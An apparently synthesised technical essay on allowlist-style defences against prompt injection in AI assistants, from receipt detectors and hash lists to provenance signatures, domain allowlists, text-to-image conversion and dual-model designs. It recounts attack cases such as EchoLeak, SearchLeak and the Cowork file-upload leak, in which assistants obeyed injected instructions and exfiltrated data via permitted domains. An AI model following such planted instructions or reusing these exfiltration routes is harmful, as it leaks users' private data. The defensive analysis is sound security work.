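The energy score, for example, is

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

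where zₖ is the logit for class k. With T = 1, the logits 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −8.0, while 2, 1 and 1 give about −2.6. The second picture has the higher energy, so the detector considers it less familiar. (To fit the rule with the threshold, the detector uses −E as its score.)

The operator chooses the threshold using known receipts. If 95 per cent of them must pass, the other 5 per cent are false rejections. A company that handles 5,000 receipts a month would therefore wrongly refuse 250 of them. A lower threshold refuses fewer receipts but admits more pictures that are not receipts.

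### How these detectors withstand attack

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen normal picture as more familiar than a randomly chosen foreign one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50 per cent.

Stoica and colleagues attacked several detectors by slightly changing foreign pictures to raise the scores the detectors gave them. The normal pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the AUROC of the confidence score was 3.76 per cent. This means the detector ranked an altered foreign picture as more familiar than a normal one about 96 times in 100.

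Their own detector, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of each picture and scores every copy. It uses the median score and favours pictures whose scores vary little between copies. Adding ROSS to the confidence score raised the AUROC under the same attack to 52.65 per cent, a large improvement but hardly better than guessing. Their results with another base score show that more noise gives more protection up to a point, but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

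| Amount of noise | AUROC without an attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 50.46% |

These attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on ROSS and found it weaker than the standard one, but they used only five noisy copies and a smaller permitted change. The result is encouraging, but one adaptive attack by the detector's inventors doesn't rule out a better one.

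Gursoy and Mansard are more cautious about their own detector, TriScore, which combines energy and consistency with an estimate of how close the classifier is to changing its answer. They tested it on four networks against ten attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. Its average AUROC was between 62 and 72 per cent, higher than that of any of the 15 detectors they compared it with. They state that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. They also found that attack pictures made to evade TriScore often evaded several older detectors, so replacing one detector with another may not help much.

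Training on attacked pictures can make a detector more robust. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector without this training scored 93.1 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0 under a strong attack. With the training, it scored 87.4 and 70.2. *HALO* (2025) uses a simple two-dimensional example to argue that a classifier needs training on attacked versions of both normal and foreign inputs to detect foreign inputs reliably.

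None of these experiments used receipts. A detector for one narrow class of document might do better than a detector for ten kinds of everyday object, but the operator would have to test that with attacks designed for the detector in use. The attacker's picture must both pass the detector and have the intended effect on the assistant. This makes the attack harder, but the two requirements don't conflict, and a picture with more than a million spare bits has enough room to meet both.

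### A genuine receipt with an added line

Even a perfect receipt detector would admit a bill with an instruction printed below the total, because the bill is a receipt. The attacker wouldn't need to perturb the image, so making the detector more resistant to adaptive attacks wouldn't keep the bill out.

A detector that looks for unusual receipts might do better, but an added line 800 pixels wide and 20 high covers less than 1 per cent of the 1,176 by 1,568 pixel frame, so a score that summarises the whole picture may hardly change. *RODEO* includes a comparable test on MVTec, a collection of product photographs where abnormal items often have only a small scratch or dent. Even after training on attacked pictures, its detector scored 61.5 on unaltered photographs and 14.9 under attack, its worst result on any of the nine collections.

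Real receipts contain many instructions to the reader, such as to keep the bill, return goods within 30 days or rate the service, so narrowing the permitted class to receipts without instructions would exclude real ones. Separating these instructions from ones meant for the assistant requires a detector trained to recognise attacks, which is closer to a denylist than an allowlist. Dish names are also hard to check, because a restaurant can call a dish whatever it likes and the operator can't list every name in advance.

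A content check can still reject unrelated pictures, such as a photograph of a cat, which makes it harder for an employee to use the assistant as a general chatbot. It will also reject some crumpled or badly lit receipts, so the operator should send doubtful pictures to the accounts department instead of refusing them. The check is much less useful for a public chatbot, because its users may have a legitimate reason to send almost any kind of picture.

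## Admitting only known files and sources

A gate can determine exactly whether the operator has already approved a file, whereas a classifier has to estimate what a picture shows. This exact check suits a furniture shop whose assistant only answers questions about the 20,000 pictures in its catalogue, but not an application that accepts receipts, since each receipt is a new photograph.

### Listing files by their hashes

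The shop computes a cryptographic hash of each approved picture. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The gate hashes each incoming file x and admits it only if the result is on the list:

H(x) ∈ {h₁, h₂, …, hₙ}

To get a different picture past this check, an attacker has to find one whose hash matches any of the 20,000 on the list. No known practical method does much better than guessing. Each guess succeeds with probability 20,000/2²⁵⁶, so the attacker would need about 2²⁴² guesses, far more than any computer could make. In practice, the system admits a new picture only if someone adds its hash to the list.

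The attacker may therefore target the list. Anyone with write access to the stored hashes can add one, so the shop should restrict that access as tightly as access to the gate's code. A supplier could also submit a hostile picture for the catalogue and hope that staff approve it.

If the shop uses a weak hash function, the supplier could also prepare a harmless picture and a hostile one with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and send the hostile one later. Finding such a pair, called a collision, is easier than matching an existing hash because the attacker chooses both files. It would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256, but researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so the shop shouldn't use those.

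Exact matching is also inflexible. If a customer takes a screenshot of a catalogue picture, or an app saves it again as a JPEG, the hash changes and the gate rejects the file.

### Why perceptual hashes lose the guarantee

A perceptual hash would accept the screenshot, because it gives similar pictures similar codes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, describe the usual steps. Software shrinks the picture or removes its colour, extracts some features and converts them into a short code. The picture matches an entry if the distance D between the two codes is below a threshold Δ:

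D(H(x), hᵢ) < Δ

For binary codes, D is the number of bits that differ.

If the code has 64 bits and the gate allows up to 10 of them to differ, each entry matches about 184 billion codes, or one in 100 million of all possible codes. With 20,000 entries on the list, a random code has about a one in 5,000 chance of matching one of them.

Attackers can create false matches deliberately instead of relying on chance. Companies mainly use perceptual hashes in denylists, to find copies of known illegal images, so researchers have studied how to cause false alarms by making a harmless picture match a forbidden one. The same method would let a hostile picture match an approved one on an allowlist.

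*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reports forcing such matches for about 90 per cent of images with NeuralHash, a 96-bit function designed by Apple. Some of the altered images had visible patches of colour, but a gate that compares only codes would not detect these. Zhang and colleagues report a single method that fools NeuralHash and three other widely used functions. Their attacker must know the threshold and the code of a listed picture. If the shop's catalogue is public, anyone who can run the hash function can compute the codes.

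Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, searched for collisions without using knowledge of NeuralHash's design. Finding a collision in a 96-bit hash should take about 2⁴⁸ evaluations, but they found several among pictures of faces after only 2¹⁶, or 65,536. They were looking for any two matching pictures, which is easier than finding a match for a particular entry, but the result still suggests that real pictures are spread much less evenly across the codes than the one in 5,000 estimate assumes.

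An attacker may not need to manipulate the hash. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that perceptual hashes tolerate cropping, blurring and watermarks. A watermark is often text laid over a picture, so a catalogue picture with a short hostile instruction written across it might still match.

The shop can avoid this by using the perceptual hash only to find the closest catalogue picture, then giving the model the shop's stored copy. An attacker can still choose which catalogue picture the model receives, but can't add anything to it. However, the model also won't see legitimate additions, such as a circle the customer has drawn around a table leg.

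### Signatures and provenance records

With digital signatures, the operator can list trusted signers instead of individual files. Each signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and the gate checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes the signed data, the check fails. The list can stay short while the signers keep producing new files, but the operator depends on their judgement about what to sign.

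The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for attaching signed histories to media. Each history, called a Content Credential or manifest, has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, such as how someone made or edited it. The claim connects the assertions to the signer, and the signature protects the whole record. Every manifest must include a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties it to the file. A checker tests whether the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list.

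These checks do not establish that the content is safe or even true. If an employee photographs a poster bearing an instruction for AI systems to approve every claim, the camera's signature is valid, the file is unchanged and the record correctly describes an unedited photograph, but the model still receives the instruction.

Another difficulty for an allowlist is that a signature may not identify a person or organisation. According to C2PA's explainer, the software or hardware that performed an operation signs the record, and only extensions to the core standard cover the identity of people or organisations. A credential might therefore show that a particular model of phone took a picture, but an attacker can buy the same phone. For the receipt assistant, an employee's login is better evidence of who sent the file.

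A signing device can also sign something it didn't capture. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an untrusted device can authenticate only the data it receives, so it will sign a fake video stream that an attacker feeds into it. In September 2025, Adam Horshack exploited the Nikon Z6 III's multiple exposure mode to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025).

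Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, report that months later one of Adobe's checking tools still marked the signature as valid. Another tool marked it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. The standard makes revocation checks optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. They changed the location stored in a photograph taken with a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. This contradicts the claim in C2PA's explainer that any alteration to the file or its record, however insignificant, would break the match.

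Altered location data matters little if the gate discards metadata. Failing to check whether a certificate has been revoked is more serious, because someone with a stolen signing key can sign any picture. C2PA recommends storing the certificate's status in the manifest, but a status recorded at signing can't show a later revocation, so the gate should check the current status itself.

The gate should also verify the signature before it rebuilds the file, since rebuilding changes the bytes that the hash covers. It should require a hard binding, because C2PA also allows soft bindings, which use a watermark or a fingerprint of the content to recover a manifest separated from its file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites an analysis in which a crafted file could be given another file's provenance history through a soft binding. This attack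 resembles attacks on perceptual hashes.

Legitimate files may also lack provenance records. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a manifest may disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts a file. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, but an allowlist must either accept or reject each file. If the receipt gate required a credential, it would reject photographs from honest employees whose phones don't sign them.

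### Permitted websites and document collections

A domain allowlist lets an assistant fetch material only from listed websites. A corpus allowlist lets it search only a chosen collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. Both treat material as trustworthy because of where it is stored, which makes sense only if trusted people control everything stored there.

Many respectable sites carry content that their owners didn't write. A code-hosting service publishes files from anyone with an account, and a shop's product pages may include customer reviews. A company's shared drive can also contain documents from suppliers. If one of these sources is on the allowlist, an attacker can add text to it without breaking in or getting a new domain listed.

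Web developers met this problem with Content Security Policy (CSP), a browser mechanism that lets a website list the domains its pages may load scripts from. CSP is mainly meant to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside someone else's web page. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) extracted policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages, removed duplicates, and automatically tested the remaining 26,011.

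| Policies | Number | Listed an unsafe domain | Bypassable for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The 94.72 per cent figure overstates the problem with domain lists, because 84.38 per cent of all policies also permitted scripts written directly into the page, which removes the protection regardless of which domains are listed. The strict policies are a fairer test because they excluded both that setting and entries that allowed every host. Of these 2,437 policies, 1,015 still listed a domain that an attacker could use.

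The listed sites were not obviously hostile or careless. Some offered JSONP, a service that returns data as a script calling a function named in the request, so an attacker could load the script and choose the function. Others hosted AngularJS, a popular programming library that could execute instructions an attacker had placed in the vulnerable page. Developers had little reason to remove either feature, because it became dangerous only when another site listed the domain. Fourteen of the 15 most commonly listed domains had features of this kind.

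Longer lists are harder to keep safe. The median policy listed 12 hosts. If each host had an independent 5 per cent chance of offering something unsafe, a list of 12 would have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one such host. Weichselbaum and colleagues consider their counts a lower bound, since automated tests miss flaws specific to one application.

CSP lets a developer allow only part of a site, but a redirect on any listed domain could bypass that restriction. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended identifying scripts by hash or nonce instead of by location. A nonce is a random single-use value that the website attaches to its own scripts.

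These historical figures are for browsers, so they don't estimate how often an AI assistant's domain list would fail. A browser runs a permitted script exactly as written, whereas a model may ignore a hostile instruction. But an ordinary sentence in a review can influence the model, so an attacker needs no special feature on the site.

For a corpus, the operator can copy approved documents into a separate collection and list their hashes. Staff then have to approve each new version. A live shared drive is more convenient, but anyone who can edit it can change what the assistant reads.

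### Permitted domains in data leaks

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved failures in controlling both what Copilot read and what its interface loaded. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, and anyone who knew the employee's address could send email to it. A separate list limited the domains from which the interface could load images. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the researchers' account.

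The attacker emailed the employee instructions worded as ordinary business text, which got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. Copilot followed the instructions and put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The interface loads images automatically, so it would send the data to whoever controlled that address without the employee clicking anything.

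The domain list blocked requests to the attacker's server, but it permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch another address on request. The attacker could send the data through Teams to that server, because the list checked only the first destination.

The flaw behind EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media. Researchers demonstrated the attack on a real product, and Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025. The company said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

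A similar weakness appeared in Copilot a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to Copilot's search page. The link contained text that Copilot treated as a prompt. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's version of the account, the data left through Bing's image search, which was on the permitted list and would fetch an address the attacker chose. The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed this flaw too before anyone exploited it.

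A permitted service can leak data without forwarding it anywhere. Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, limits outgoing connections to a list of domains by default. Willison (2026) describes how the security firm PromptArmor got around this limit through Anthropic's own API, which was on the list and accepts file uploads from any customer. PromptArmor's hidden instructions included an API key for an attacker's account, so the agent uploaded the user's files to that account, where the attacker could retrieve them. The domain check did not prevent this because the user and the attacker were customers of the same service.

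An allowlisted domain can also change owners, because anyone can register it if it expires and becomes available. Nightfall AI, a data security vendor, describes a September 2025 case called ForcedLeak, in which instructions submitted through a public sales form led Salesforce's Agentforce to send customer data to a domain that had expired but was still on the allowlist.

These lists still stop simpler attacks. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* (2026) says that data theft is likely to fail if an agent can't send traffic to a domain the attacker controls. For each entry, the operator needs to find out who can publish there, whether the service will fetch from or forward to other addresses, whether outsiders can have accounts, and when the registration expires. The gate also has to check every redirect against the list.

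If the receipt assistant needed exchange rates, the operator could write a small program that requests one fixed address at a central bank and accepts only numbers in reply. The model would never choose an address, so the operator would not need to allow a whole domain.

### Cameras and microphones

Source lists are least useful when an assistant takes in live images or sound. The operator can approve a phone and the person logged in to it, but not everyone whose words or images the phone might pick up. Its camera may capture a poster, a stranger's T-shirt or a screen in the background, and its microphone may capture a colleague at the next desk, a loudspeaker announcement or a television programme.

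*Signing Right Away* proposes hardware that protects the data between the sensor and the signature, which would make it harder to insert a fake video stream. But if someone points the camera at a screen, the device will correctly sign a photograph of whatever the screen shows.

An operator could instead allowlist people by having the gate recognise approved voices. This again relies on an estimate, and a recording or an imitation might fool the gate. An approved speaker may also read someone else's words aloud. If two people talk at once, the software has to separate their voices before deciding which one to pass on.

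Controlling the physical surroundings can be more effective. A camera above a conveyor belt in a locked factory captures little except the products, although a supplier could still print something on the packaging. A voice assistant that records only while the user holds down a button is less likely to pick up other people.

Some systems can't work without input from strangers. A delivery robot needs to read street names, road signs and notices about closed entrances, and its operator can't list everyone who might put up a sign or notice.

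## Converting every input to one permitted form

The delivery robot's operator can still control the form in which a sign reaches the model. In this design, the allowlist for untrusted material permits only one form, such as plain text. The gate converts everything else to that form and rejects what it can't convert. This goes further than re-encoding, which turns one picture file into another. Some researchers convert pictures to text, and others do the reverse.

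### Pictures and speech as text

In the receipt assistant, character recognition software would extract the words from the photograph, and the gate would pass on only those words. For a voice note, it would pass on only a transcript.

The model receives the text recogniser's transcript instead of the picture. Two pictures with the same transcript are therefore identical to the model, so a perturbation computed for its visual encoder has no effect unless it also changes the transcript. Puzzles made of symbols are also lost, because they contain no letters to extract.

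Text can also carry less hostile content than an image. If the gate permits 1,000 characters from a set of 100, the transcript can hold about 6,600 bits, roughly 1/400 of the capacity of a 336-by-336-pixel image. But an instruction to approve a claim fits in fewer than 100 characters, and the conversion preserves its words.

Converting images to text may even make the model more likely to obey commands hidden in them. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid commands in documents that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, had to answer questions about. The commands told it to add a marker to its answer or to change the answer's format. The model carried out 1.11 per cent of them when it received images of the pages, 41.80 per cent when it received text that recognition software had extracted from those images, and 70.96 per cent when it received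 the original text. Correcting the software's errors in the commands had no clear effect on how often the model obeyed, so a few misread letters are little protection.

Conversion also loses information. On a receipt, the layout shows which price belongs to which dish and whether a number is the total or the cash handed over. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested language models on questions about 812 pictures, giving them either the picture or text extracted by one recognition program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. These are the results for undamaged pictures.

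| Model | Documents, receipts and similar: picture | Same, text only | Charts, diagrams and tables: picture | Same, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.58% | 52.90% | 49.70% | 26.36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking mode) | 79.05% | 65.15% | 69.70% | 48.79% |

A better text recogniser might reduce the losses, but a transcript of the words on a chart cannot show the slope of a line. A transcript of speech likewise omits tone and background sounds, so a sarcastic "yes" reads the same as a sincere one.

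A caption can describe objects as well as words. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) presents a caption-based method called ECSO. If the model's first answer to a picture seems unsafe, the model describes the picture and answers again from the description alone. Models learn most of their refusals from text, so users may be able to obtain forbidden output through pictures, which ECSO is meant to prevent. *SafeCap* (2026) points out that such methods depend on what the caption retains and on how safely the model responds to text.

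ECSO isn't a strict allowlist, because the model receives the picture before the caption replaces it. It also applies only to requests that include an image, according to *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), so a harmful request encoded as text bypasses it.

### The converter as a target

An attacker can target the converter instead of the main model, because the converter still processes the hostile file. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) reports an attack on an AI agent that received captions from a separate captioning model. The attackers had full access to the captioner and perturbed images to make it write text of their choosing, which the agent could then act on. That text appeared in 92 per cent of captions, and the attack achieved its goal 31 per cent of the time.

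In that test, the agent's main model also received the image. Withholding the image would not have helped, because the hostile words arrived in the caption.

A character recogniser's output is more constrained than that of a captioner, which can write any sentence about any picture. But many recent recognisers are vision-language models, and they can follow an instruction instead of copying it. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy commands from page images without obeying them, it did so 67 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the command. Some of the failures may have been misreadings.

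Older programs such as Tesseract, a widely used open-source recogniser, can't follow instructions, but their accuracy varies greatly by language. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) reports a word error rate for Tesseract of 0.31 per cent on clean English documents and 40.10 per cent on Korean ones. olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model trained for recognition, had an error rate of 4.03 per cent on the Korean documents. A company with Korean receipts may therefore have to accept a converter that an attacker can instruct. If so, the company should at least give that converter no tools and no access to other claims.

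### Scanning the words but forwarding the picture

Many systems use character recognition only as a scanner. *DefenSee* (2025), for example, extracts an image's text to check it for threats to the main model. Scanning preserves the image's layout and objects, but it is weaker than conversion because the model still receives any line the recogniser misses, whereas conversion would leave that line out. An attacker can therefore evade the scanner with writing that the model can read and the scanner can't.

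In July 2026 DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, claimed to have found writing that models could interpret but scanners based on character recognition could not. According to IT-Online, skewing the text or distorting its perspective was enough to defeat the scanners. DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable to its wider attack, which hides instructions in images in public code repositories. The account includes no success rates or description of the scanners.

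Independent evidence makes the claim plausible. *Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software extracted four fields from 347 scanned receipts and invoices, with about a quarter of the scans left upright and the rest rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

| Software | Fields correct, all upright | Fields correct, mixed rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 49.06% | 24.06% |
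| docTR | 64.54% | 15.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.62% | 68.16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.10% | 69.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.82% | 46.61% |

The score for docTR, another open-source recogniser, fell to about a quarter of its upright value, as one would expect if it extracted almost nothing from the rotated images. Gemini 2.5 Flash was barely affected, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's result shows that the gap depends on the model. Goswami and colleagues tested ordinary rotation rather than skewed attack text, so their results support the general mechanism but not DeepKeep's specific claim.

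Turning the pictures upright first restored nearly all of Tesseract's and docTR's accuracy. This would help with a sideways photograph, but an attacker could print one slanted line on an otherwise upright receipt, and straightening the whole page would leave that line slanted.

A scanner and a model could also read different messages in the same picture if they process it at different sizes. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images, each with one text in sharp outlines over another in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the six commercial models they tested read the outlined text well but almost never extracted all of the shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, the models could read only the shaded text.

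*SoK* (2024), a survey with its own experiments, reports that adding a text-recognition check to MiniGPT4, an older open model, gave only limited protection against harmful questions written in pictures. A variant in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) gives the model the recognised text but still passes it the image as well.

### Text as pictures

Converting in the opposite direction, from text to images, relies on a weakness in how models follow instructions. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian et al., 2026) argues that developers teach models to follow instructions mostly through written examples, while images appear in training mainly as things to describe or answer questions about. A model may therefore read an instruction in an image correctly but be less likely to follow it than the same instruction in text.

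They first gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image. For example, one instruction was to write about a cat and the other to write about a dog. When only one instruction was present, all six models followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or in an image. When the two conflicted, the models favoured the typed instruction by a factor ranging from 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 for Kimi-K2.6.

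The Pictionary defence draws all untrusted text as black letters on a white background and sends the model the picture instead of the text. The operator's instructions and the user's request remain text. The software doesn't try to find or remove attacks. Because it draws every pixel itself, an attacker who supplies the text can't add a perturbation to the picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. DirectInject combines four documents, such as an email and a CV, with 14 hostile goals, and an attack succeeds if the model tries to use the tool the attacker named. In AgentDojo, an agent does banking, travel or office tasks and finds hostile instructions in the material its tools return. The attacks used seven fixed templates. In each table cell, the first figure is for text and the second for images.

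| Model | DirectInject: attack success | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: user's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 90.4% → 90.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 70.5% → 62.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 92.7% → 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0.0% | 14.6% → 0.0% | 50.3% → 43.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 71.4% → 64.9% |
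| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | 88.8% → 90.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 84.7% → 84.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | 87.1% → 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | 77.7% → 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 63.8% → 52.0% |

Drawing the text never made an attack more successful, but four models still failed on about half of the DirectInject cases or more.

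Converting inputs to images reduces performance more when the task needs exact characters. In simulated customer service, three models' task completion rates fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. In a programming test, Kimi-K2.6 did equally well with images, but the share of problems solved fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, because one misread character can make an edit fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied only 92.7 per cent of items such as amounts, account numbers and email addresses from images. Images also raised the cost of using the models by 26 to 55 per cent in the customer service and programming tests.

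In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned the untrusted text into speech. Attack success on DirectInject fell from 27.3 to 1.3 per cent for GPT-Audio Mini and from 50.5 to 15.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. They present this as a proof of concept and don't recommend deploying it.

### Attackers who adapt to the pictures

Zhang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Two automated systems refined attacks separately for text and for images, and seven human experts spent 144 hours looking for others. The researchers then tested six models on 45 AgentDojo banking cases, using every attack found, and counted a case as compromised if any attack worked.

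| Model | Compromised with text | Compromised with images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

This test is demanding. The benefit is very large for Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost disappears for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The two models that were hardest to attack through text gained little.

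Liu and colleagues independently tested six models and also found that protection depends on the model and the command. Every model was less likely to obey a command to add a marker or change the format of its answer when the command was in an image rather than in text. But Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 77.96 per cent of commands in images to replace its answer with a fixed phrase, compared with 98.73 per cent in text. When the command was on a separate page, using images lowered the success rate of commands to add a marker by 37 percentage points if the attacker tried one wording, but by only 3 points if the attacker could try eight.

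A page that is easier to read also helps the attacker. Larger type and higher resolution each made Qwen3-VL-8B at least 25 percentage points more likely to obey the replacement command. An operator can't simply make the page harder to read, because the lowest-quality pages also led to worse answers to the user's question.

Liu and colleagues then blocked the rest of the same model from using the vectors at the command's position. This stopped the model from obeying text commands to add a marker, but for commands in images the success rate fell only from 53.13 to 46.88 per cent, because the visual encoder had spread the command to vectors elsewhere on the page. A gate that removes a hostile line therefore has to erase it from the pixels before encoding.

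### What each direction assumes

Converting every input to text makes sense if the main danger lies in the pixels or if the model's safeguards work better on text, while converting to images makes sense if the model is more likely to obey instructions in text than in images. Zhang and colleagues argue that both conditions can hold, because refusing a harmful request and obeying an instruction are separate behaviours, and models may do both less reliably with images. On this view, converting to text suits a public chatbot whose users try to get around its refusals, and converting to images suits an assistant that reads other people's documents.

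The evidence on refusals is more mixed. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), harmful requests made with one automated method succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4 per cent of the time as text and 4.9 per cent as images. Against Qwen3-VL, the figures were 71.6 and 72.9 per cent. Operators therefore have to measure the difference on the model they use and repeat the test when the model changes.

Training can also reduce the protection. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. They didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so part of the increase may come from a greater tendency to follow instructions in general. Still, developers who train models to operate computers from screenshots could unintentionally weaken this defence.

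Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a photographed receipt. It could help with PDF invoices, provided the gate sends only the rendered pages.

For photographs, the operator could combine the two directions by extracting the words and redrawing them in a standard font. The attacker would no longer control the pixels, and the model would receive any instruction as an image of text, which it may be less likely to follow. But Zhang and colleagues tested only material that began as text, so the benefit for photographs is unmeasured. The recogniser and then the model would also both have to read the amount on the receipt correctly.

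## Passing on only numbers and fixed choices

The model that files a claim reads the words on a receipt whether they arrive as text or as a picture. The strictest allowlist prevents this by splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted file but can't act, and a privileged model chooses actions without reading untrusted material directly. The quarantined model can pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed set. The privileged model can learn that a receipt came to 48.20 euros, but it can't receive a sentence printed on the receipt.

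### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed this division for assistants that handle a user's email. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, such as one that sends messages. The quarantined model has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

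Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1 and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarise $VAR1. The controller puts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model, which never reads the email, then outputs an instruction to display $VAR2.

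Such placeholders, now often called opaque variables, are enough when the next step is the same whatever the email contains, but not when the privileged model has to decide something based on the contents, such as whether a total is above a limit. For such decisions, Willison already allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model sorts a text into a fixed set of categories and the controller passes on the answer after checking that it is one of them.

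Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that lets text through to the privileged model wastes all the effort. The attacker can also address the person who reads the summary, and might persuade them to paste private data into a website.

A hidden value can also do damage. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, gives an example in which an attacker influences the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply, which the system then sends. The notes leak even though the attacker has added no tool call. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, addresses this weakness. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a sequence of program steps and checks each step's inputs and outputs so that data goes only where it should.

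### Ranking types by how much they can carry

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, turned Willison's exception into a general rule. It labels each piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Anything computed from labelled data inherits the labels, and FIDES checks them before every tool call.

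FIDES can also record a value's type and rank types by the amount of information they can carry:

true or false ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The symbol ⊑ means that the type on the left can carry no more information than the type on the right. A true-or-false value carries at most one bit, while free text has no limit. The operator can therefore let an untrusted true-or-false value influence an important action but forbid untrusted text from doing so.

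In one example, a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers true or false, and the planner (the privileged model) reads only that answer. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

Constrained decoding guarantees that the answer follows a schema, which is a description of the permitted output. Each time the model chooses a token, software rules out every token that would break the schema. An injected sentence can still change "false" to "true", but it can't add text that the schema doesn't permit.

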